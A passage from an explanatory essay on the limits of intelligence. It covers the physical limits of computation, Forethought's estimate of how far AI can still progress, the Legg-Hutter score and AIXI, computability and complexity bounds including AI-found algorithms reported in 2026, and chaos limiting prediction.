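Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, a kilogram of which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the matter's natural electromagnetic forces did the computing, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations a second. (Reading out the results would be slow. At 10^12 bits a second, a memory of even 10^23 bits would take thousands of years to read.) A common rough figure for the human brain is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Each of those might take thousands of operations on single bits, but the kilogram of matter would still be faster by about twenty orders of magnitude. If there is a ceiling not far above human intelligence, the limits on energy and storage don't set it.

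### Heat and size

The obvious way to get more computing is to build a bigger computer, but a bigger computer has trouble getting rid of its heat. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a formula for the largest ball that can cool itself just by glowing:

R = 3σT^4/P

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, T is the highest temperature the ball can stand, and P is the heat it produces per cubic metre. Molecular matter melts above about 3,600 kelvin. Even at that temperature, a ball producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly like a computer chip, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. Pumping coolant through the ball would help, but the pipes would take up space that could have held processors.

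The volume of a ball of radius R grows as R^3, but the surface through which heat can leave grows only as R^2. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) shows that the total speed of an irreversible computer therefore grows in proportion to its surface. A reversible computer can do better, but at any temperature above absolute zero, each of its steps still gives off some heat, and faster steps give off more. Its total speed can therefore grow at most as R^(5/2). *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) points out that its speed could grow in proportion to its volume only at absolute zero.

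Sandberg's post has an example that fits this rule. A ball of quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of very small circuit, could have a radius of about 470 metres at full speed. At 3% of full speed it would give off a thousandth as much heat per cubic metre, so its radius could be 470 kilometres. Each part would run about thirty times slower, but the ball would contain a billion times as much material, so it would do about 30 million times as many operations a second.

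### Size and delay

Signals can't travel faster than light, so they need more time to cross a mind spread over a larger space. Sandberg measures this delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time one local processing step takes. In a human brain, a signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres in a millisecond. A neuron also takes about a millisecond to complete a cycle, so the ratio is about one.

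The table compares the brain with three larger systems. "Zeus" is Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. With a radius above about 9,800 kilometres, the pressure inside would crush the carbon's chemical bonds. "Uranos" is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of machines that surrounds the sun at the Earth's distance and captures its light. The larger systems use light signals and take a trillionth of a second for each step.

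| System | Width | Time for a signal to cross | Local steps in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | 10 cm | 0.001 seconds | 1 |
| Planet-sized computer (Zeus) | 18,000 km | 0.06 seconds | 60 billion |
| Computer the size of the sun | 1.4 million km | 4.6 seconds | 5 trillion |
| Dyson sphere (Uranos) | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 10^15 |

A planet-sized mind wouldn't have to be slower than a person. The human brain acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays made it think more slowly than we do. But if a thought required signals to cross the whole mind a hundred times, it would take a tenth of a second in a brain, 6 seconds in Zeus, nearly 8 minutes in the sun-sized computer and more than a day in Uranos. In a computer the size of a brain, light would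 cross the 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, so the computer's parts could exchange signals three million times as fast as the brain's do.

Sandberg proposes organising large minds in layers, as brains already are. Small, fast parts would do most of the work, and slower, wider systems would step in when necessary. It isn't clear whether the result would be one mind or a society of minds. The distinction matters for ranks of intelligence because a society can outperform each of its members even if none of them is cleverer than a human.

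Zeus also shows how much a large computer would depend on reversibility. Most of its interior would be wiring, with the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick around the outside. At 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate only 10^10 watts, enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. The layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 of Sandberg's processing nodes, which together would take 5 × 10^40 steps a second. (His own count of 5 × 10^37 nodes wouldn't fit inside the planet.) On average, a node could erase only one bit every 200 million steps. Uranos, with much of the sun's power available, could erase about 8 × 10^45 bits a second, but signals would take minutes to travel between its parts.

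### Growth beyond the solar system

A civilisation could not keep increasing its energy use exponentially for long. Dutil and Dumas calculate that at 2% growth a year, it would take 466 years for people to use all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, 1,533 years to use the sun's entire output and 2,729 years to use the output of the whole Milky Way. The last step is impossible because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so people could not reach all of it in that time.

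*Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow*, a mailing-list post, gives the general argument. A civilisation that expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light can settle a ball of radius at most ct in time t. If energy is spread fairly evenly through space, the energy within reach then grows as t^3. Cubic growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After a thousand years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. In a flat galaxy like ours, growth would be slower than cubic once the ball's diameter exceeded the thickness of the disc of stars.

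Any exponential trend in total computing power must therefore end, and fairly soon by historical standards. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a calculation that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. The physicist Lawrence Krauss later said we have less than 400 years left. Both figures rest on generous assumptions, such as expansion at the speed of light.

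### How much room is left for AI

The research organisation Forethought estimates how far today's AI is from the limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note it describes as rough. The estimate is in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the table below, a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation.

| Source of growth | Steps in the estimate | Orders of magnitude |
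| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 5 to learn as efficiently as a human, then 4 to 10 more | 12 |
| Chips | From 10^13 FLOP per joule to 3 × 10^19 | 6 |
| Energy captured on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply | 5 |
| The rest of the sun's output | A billion times as much energy again | 9 |
| Total | | 32 |

The chip estimate starts from Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That leaves 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, six and a half orders of magnitude above today's level. The figure for today's level is reasonable, since Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. If energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, that equals 6 × 10^12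 operations at 8 bits.

The allowance of 10 erasures is more doubtful. An 8-bit multiplier of the usual design has 64 AND gates, each of which loses information, so a chip could get close to 10 only if most of its intermediate steps were reversible. This might lower the estimate by about one order of magnitude, but a fully reversible chip could go well beyond the estimate.

Present chip technology, known as CMOS, has a lower ceiling. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

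energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V^2

N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, with one wire for each, and Q is the heat from one switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. They take Q to be 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because random heat would keep flipping a switch that used much less. N could be from 30 to 3,000.

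Drawing values at random from such ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Adjusted for precision, this is about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the estimate around 2044. The limit applies to one technology and doesn't cover reversible, optical or analogue computers.

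Engineers also find ways around hardware limits. A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine concluded that GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040 if slow memory held back AI, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

The estimate that energy on Earth could add five orders of magnitude depends on two very large increases. Forethought reckons that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 10 to 30%, and that solar power could increase the whole energy supply 3,000 times. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, so a 3,000-fold increase means collecting 60,000 terawatts, about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth (174,000 terawatts). Dutil and Dumas put the climate limit at 127 terawatts, only six times present use. If that limit held, energy on Earth would add just under three orders of magnitude rather than five. The limit is partly an external constraint, since people could cool the planet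 by other means or move the computers into space. The sun's total output of 4 × 10^26 watts leaves room for another nine orders or so.

### The comparison with human learning

The software estimate is the largest part of the 32 and has the weakest support. It compares AI training with the computing that a human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP a second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which meant that developers would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP. If one operation in the trained model were as useful as one in a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computing as the brain to learn, which gives the first five orders of magnitude.

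The rest come from guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists them.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
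| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14. Forethought lowered the top figure to 10^10 because 14 orders of magnitude seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. The range beyond human learning is therefore 4 to 10 orders. Adding the first five gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

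The largest guess, about data, relies on a rule of thumb that a language model should see about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, so by this rule it would need 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, but Forethought counts only one piece for each second of life, or 10^9 in total. The shortage depends heavily on that choice, and would be a thousand times smaller if each second of sight and sound counted as a thousand pieces.

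The figure for AI training was also too high for the models of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028. With the 2026 figure in place of 10^29, AI is three orders less efficient than human learning and not five, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to about 10. (A run of 10^29 may still come. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 by the end of the decade.)

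It is also unclear whether the two kinds of learning are comparable. A language model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages in one training run, which would take a person many lifetimes. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 10^24 figure leaves out evolution's contribution. Both points suggest that AI is closer to human efficiency than the estimate implies. But nobody has measured how much computing a brain does. If the true figure is 10^13 FLOP a second, human learning is a hundred times more efficient than Forethought assumed, and AI has two more orders of magnitude of room to improve.

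Forethought's later work gives a wider range for software, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from the first AI that could take over AI research. It also notes, as a reason for scepticism, that the largest known gain in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude over three years, for GPT-2. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, co-author Tom Davidson said he had interviewed people about possible gains and asked them to guess the size of each. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range he used.

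Effective compute could grow by a total of 22 to 36 orders of magnitude: 6 to 16 from software, 2 to 6 from chips and 14 from energy. If it kept growing tenfold a year, as it has recently, it would reach even the upper limit in 36 years. Long before then, progress would stall until someone built most of a Dyson sphere.

### From resources to ability

Physical limits imply one kind of ceiling on intelligence. A finite region can hold only finitely many bits, so by Paul Christiano's argument about fixed computation, a mind inside it has a best possible way of behaving over a fixed time. But the formulas for these limits are in joules, bits and seconds, and they don't show how good that behaviour would be.

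Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to close this gap by defining intelligence as the useful work a system brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This speculative proposal links intelligence to Landauer's limit. But it measures efficiency, so a simple switch that starts a large, useful machine could score very well without being able to solve any hard problem.

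Adding computing resources can also help surprisingly little. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the beginning of time. A row of 400 on-off switches has more possible settings than that. If there is a shortcut to the right setting, a laptop might find it in a second. But if the only way is to try them all, a computer made from the entire universe could not be sure of finding it, and doubling the computer's resources would let it handle only one more switch.

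## What mathematics rules out

Physics limits the resources a mind can have, but we need mathematics to show how well any mind could use them. Proving anything about the best possible mind requires a definition of intelligence exact enough to calculate with. The best-known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score, the scale on which Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence.

### The Legg-Hutter score

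*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but this can represent almost any goal because each environment has its own rule for what earns a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, its best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent should notice and change its guess.

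The score adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

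Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weights favour agents that reason the same way.

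Breadth raises the score more than brilliance at one task does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it does superbly in one environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in which situations would score higher, because it can exploit a little structure in nearly any environment.

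No agent can score more than 1, because V can't exceed 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because no valid program on the machine used to measure K is the beginning of another. The highest possible score is below 1, since even the best agent guesses fair coin flips wrong half the time.

### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, reaches the maximum. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and uses the weight 2^(−K) as its initial probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what it saw and lowers the probability of the rest. Before each action, it considers everything that could happen next and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward.

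AIXI's initial probabilities are the weights in the score, so maximizing its expected reward also maximizes its score. It's the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised program may do better on a fixed set of tests, but that AIXI eventually does better as the set gets broader, provided both learn from the same data.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute the complexity K of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity is above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

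In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter concludes that real agents can get closer and closer to the maximum but never reach it. In principle, they can get as close as anyone likes. An ordinary program could look up AIXI's choices for its first million steps in a finite table, and with a long enough table it would earn almost all of AIXI's score, although nobody could work out what to write in the table. For every computable agent, there is therefore another that scores higher. The differences in score must shrink as agents approach the maximum, but Hutter suggests that a tiny lead might still decide which agent survives in a society of near-perfect agents.

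Legg and Hutter's score has a maximum, but this may not be evidence of a limit on real minds. They capped the total reward in each environment at 1 to keep the sums finite, so the score would have a maximum whatever minds were like. Hutter gives the example of a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn and more computing power can't improve on it. A world of chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer we could build is likely to find it. If a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards a perfect 1, it never explodes, but the same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity. Hutter finds the first scale more natural, though a similar choice of scale made chess progress look either steady or exponential.

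In 2025 Arle proposed that intelligence approaches an asymptote, a level it gets ever closer to but never passes. The Legg-Hutter scale has something like this limit by construction. But an asymptote could lie just above humans or very far above them, and it disappears if we rescale the score I to 1/(1 − I).

Nobody knows where people would fall on the scale. Hutter couldn't rule out that we are already close to the top, since behaviour that once looked irrational has often made sense once someone identified the right goal. But he doubted it and saw no good argument for it. Measurement can't settle the question directly. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test can only approximate it. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force also need very rapidly increasing computation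 for steady gains in score.

### Objections to the score

The length of the shortest program for a task, K, depends on the machine that runs it. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a fixed program, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits. This hardly matters for environments with very long descriptions. But a constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30, which matters a great deal for the simple environments that carry the largest weights.

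The choice of reference machine can even reverse a ranking. Any reference machine can be modified so that the program "0" means chess, while any program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its code on the old machine. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most the other half. If Deep Blue wins nearly every game, it scores about one half from chess alone. An agent that is hopeless at chess can't reach that score, however well it does at everything else. Two agents keep the same order on all reference machines only if one does at least as well as the other in every environment, and in that case we can rank them without the score.

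Other critics object to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with decisions under missing data, supports the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. Genewein and colleagues also worry that average success over all computable worlds may not be what matters in our own. Limiting the score to tasks that people care about would require strong assumptions about which tasks those are, and AIXI would lose many of its guarantees.

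AIXI also can't model a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. It therefore can't represent itself as a physical object that someone could damage or rewrite, and it can't correctly model a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory solves both problems by letting the agent reason about worlds that contain other universal agents. Real minds are part of the world they think about, so this objection affects how well AIXI models them, but it doesn't affect the proof that the score has a maximum.

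### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. If a simulated world and its inhabitants ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants wouldn't notice, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. If only one inhabitant ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation but would receive fewer observations in each hour of its own time. Speeding up its surroundings instead would give it more information and less time to think. Hutter expects the gains from extra thinking time and extra information to run out, because a limited mind can use only so much information, and there may be only so much to work out from the information it has.

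A society can outperform its members, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

The enormous computers that physics allows would help a lot on some tasks and not at all on others. A faster chess program can look further ahead and find better moves, but a tic-tac-toe program that already plays perfectly would only move sooner. If there is a highest possible level of play, players who reach it can differ only in how quickly they move.

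### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable agent can be both as simple as AIXI, whose definition fits on a page, and nearly as general. He considered programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

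For any predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every bit. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself, since otherwise one of those sequences would defeat it.

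Predictors of about that size exist. One stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the output of one that agrees with the data so far.

Legg then proved that people can't find such predictors by pure mathematics beyond a certain level of complexity. Suppose someone could prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the predictor has to be complex, so for large n no such proof exists. Legg estimated that this limit is reached at an n of around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

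A thousand bits is tiny compared with the human genome, which holds about six billion. Powerful minds can easily be complex enough to be very general, but nobody can prove that a mind more complex than a thousand bits is as general as it seems. Legg concluded that building very general predictors must eventually become an experimental subject.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very unusual. A single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, so it would need more than 10^60 steps to guess the hundredth bit. In practice, a complex mind can use built-in knowledge to avoid such a search, so complexity is useful for a reason that has little to do with Legg's unusual sequences.

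### What no algorithm can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If a program could do this, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, such as running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. Programmers still answer the question for many particular programs every day, and a cleverer mind could answer it for more.

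Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom still leaves others that cannot be proved.

It usually isn't obvious whether a hard problem is out of reach in this way. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, went unproved from 1859 until November 2026. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report, describes how Levent Alpöge then proved it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The version that a proof-checking program verified has about 17.4 million lines. Logic had never ruled out a proof, so at least in this case the limit was mathematicians' ability to find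 one.

No-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s, show that every method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, there are 16 sequences of four bits. For any first three bits, one sequence ends in 0 and another ends in 1, so every method of guessing the fourth bit from the first three is right for exactly 8 of the 16. Intelligence helps with this guess only if some sequences are more likely than others.

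If all methods have the same total over all sequences, a method that does better on some sequences must do worse on others, so no mind can rank above another on every conceivable task. Minds can be ranked only on a narrower set of tasks, such as those that arise in a world with regular patterns. The "nearly all cognitive tasks" in the definition of superintelligence are presumably tasks in our own world, which has such patterns.

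None of these theorems puts a ceiling near humans, because they apply equally to a thermostat, a person and a superintelligence.

### An infinite hierarchy of minds

Logicians have an endless ranking of unsolvable problems, the arithmetical hierarchy. Its first level contains questions such as whether there is a step at which a given program stops. A typical second-level question is whether there is an input on which a program never stops. This is harder because even someone who could look up the answer to every halting problem couldn't always answer it. More layers of "there is" and "for every" lead to still harder questions.

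Some computer scientists place minds in a hierarchy of this kind. They model a mind as a system that keeps changing as it interacts with its surroundings, and argue that such systems can do more than any ordinary computer and form infinitely many levels. On this view, human intelligence is no higher than the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and superintelligence would have to be above that level. Some problems at the second level grow faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power wouldn't allow a machine to reach it.

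The mathematics of the hierarchy is sound, but using it to rank minds is doubtful because the models gain their extra power by taking in information that no program could produce. If a computer could simulate all of physics, a mind couldn't get such information from its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues call a version of this assumption widely accepted, though not undisputed. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer could simulate. If the assumption holds, people and machines are all below the first level, so the hierarchy doesn't separate them.

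An upper limit on human abilities is also no evidence that we reach it, and no known person can solve the halting problem. A machine could be far better than people at science, strategy and everything else we do and still be an ordinary computer. So the hierarchy is neither evidence for real minds above ours nor a good argument against them.

### Problems that grow too fast

Many problems are solvable in principle but take too many steps. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, as with the row of switches, each doubling of computing power raises the largest solvable n by only one. The 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate of possible AI progress equal about 106 doublings (32 × 3.32), so they would raise the largest solvable n by about 106. The table shows how much the same increase would help with other kinds of problem, with a starting budget of 2^100 steps in the last two rows.

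| Steps needed | Largest solvable n after 10^32 times more computation |
| --- | --- |
| n | 10^32 times as large |
| n^2 | 10^16 times as large |
| n^3 | 46 billion times as large |
| 2^√n | 42,600 instead of 10,000 |
| 2^n | 206 instead of 100 |

A standard example of the last kind is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Long before 2026, researchers had reduced this to roughly 1.31^n, so 10^32 times more computation would make it possible to handle about 270 more variables instead of 106.

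Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements had a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of steps the new algorithms take is 2 to a power that grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is only slightly slower than n.

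A conjecture from 1990 that still looks plausible implies that the power can't fall to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed number below 1. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the limits people had derived from the exponential time hypothesis also follow from this weaker conjecture, with very slightly smaller exponents.

The new algorithms don't help with any problem that could physically exist. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how many variables a problem needs before they beat older methods. The estimate for an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. No algorithm in a broad class that includes it can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, or 10^1806. The universe has performed at most about 10^120 operations so far, too few to write such a problem down.

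In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, was more hopeful and thought much more efficient methods might now be possible in many areas.

### Ways around hard problems

A mind rarely has to solve the worst case exactly. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, although there are far too many possible tours to check one by one. Programs for problems like 3-SAT routinely handle industrial examples with millions of variables, because these tend to have structure that a program can exploit. An approximate answer is also often enough. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human without coming close to perfect play.

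Some problems have no known shortcut. People design ciphers so that typical keys are hard to find and a nearly correct guess is no help. Even if Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could test a key with each of its 10^40 operations a second, it would need about 10^37 seconds to try every 256-bit key, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A shortcut would break the cipher quickly, and nobody has proved that none exists.

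A superintelligence would gain most on problems with structure that people haven't yet noticed. Computational hardness limits what it can do with other problems, but we often can't tell in advance which kind a problem is.

### What AI found in 2026

Several other supposed limits proved wrong in 2026, mostly by small amounts. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n^2 steps, and many researchers believed that no method could lower the exponent by any fixed amount. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, it needs about 1.6% fewer steps for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need at least 2^1250 numbers for the algorithm to halve the work. The same idea gives an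 algorithm that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n^3, which is about 1% fewer for a billion points.

Even a tiny gain shows that the supposed limit was wrong, and others can build on it. Within six weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM, along with algorithms that beat the supposed limits for finding five, seven or any other fixed odd number of entries that sum to zero.

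The fast Fourier transform splits a signal of n data points into its frequencies in about n log n steps, where the logarithm is to base 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the standard model, which allows only additions and multiplications by constants. The computer scientist Andreas Maier described the result that December. For a billion data points, log n is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so the best possible method in this model takes about 5.5 times fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform, ignoring constant factors.

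Matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computing in AI, improved more. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that in October an OpenAI model lowered the exponent from about 2.37, the previous record, to 2.25. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers would then take a third as many operations, ignoring constant factors, but nobody had found a case where the method was faster in practice.

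Great skill at finding improvements doesn't guarantee that there are large improvements to find. In these examples, the models were much better than people at discovering algorithms, since they solved problems on which experts had been stuck for decades, but the new algorithms are barely faster than the old ones at realistic sizes.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the result that month in "The Mathocalypse".

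Suppose we want to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random split cuts about half the links. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. If no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, their guarantee is the best that any fast method can offer, although a better mind could still do better on most actual networks.

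For other problems, even a poor approximation is hard. Aaronson's August 2026 post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions an AI proof about the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid in n dimensions nearest to a given location. According to the proof, it's NP-hard to find a grid point guaranteed to be within a certain factor of the shortest distance, even though that factor grows as a power of n.

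Quantum computers can get past some limits, but the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem, which an AI system proved in November 2026, restricts how much they can help. For yes-or-no questions about a long string of data, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. Smaller savings are possible, since a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps. Searching 2^n possibilities then takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so 10^32 times more computation would add about 212 to n, compared with about 106 for an ordinary computer. Exponential savings require special structure, such as the patterns that let quantum computers factor large numbers quickly.

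Proven limits on hard problems are often much weaker than the limits researchers believe hold. The permanent of an n-by-n table is the sum of all the products you get by choosing one number from each row and column. The best known formulas for computing it use about 2^n operations. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a proof from August that any formula needs at least on the order of n^4/log n operations. For n = 100, this is roughly 10^7 operations, compared with about 10^30 for the known formulas. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved the VP versus VNP conjecture, which raises the minimum above every fixed power of n.

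P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson thinks a proof that the answer is no may be close. Such a proof would show that 3-SAT and other NP-hard problems take more steps in the worst case than any fixed power of the input size n. It wouldn't rule out solving them in 2^√n steps, which would let 10^32 times more computation solve much larger problems. If the answer were yes and the method were practical, most of the limits on hard problems described here would disappear, and the ciphers could be broken.

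## Limits on predicting and influencing the world

A mind with unlimited computing power might still make bad predictions, because reasoning can only draw out what the mind's information implies. When the same information fits many futures, the best any mind can do is give each one the right probability.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, explains why no real mind could come close to such certainty, even if the laws of physics fixed the future completely. A real mind has to rely on measurements, which always contain small errors, and in many systems those errors grow.

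### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, a starting error of e becomes, after t days,

error = e × 2^(t/T)

A weather forecast is useless once its error reaches some size E, at which it does no better than the average weather for the time of year. That happens after

t = T × log₂(E/e) days

Suppose the error starts at a hundredth of E and doubles every two days. It takes 6.6 doublings to reach E, so the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would cut the starting error to a thousandth of E, adding 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days.

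| Starting error as a share of E | Useful forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 6.6 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days |
| 1/10^55 | 1 year |

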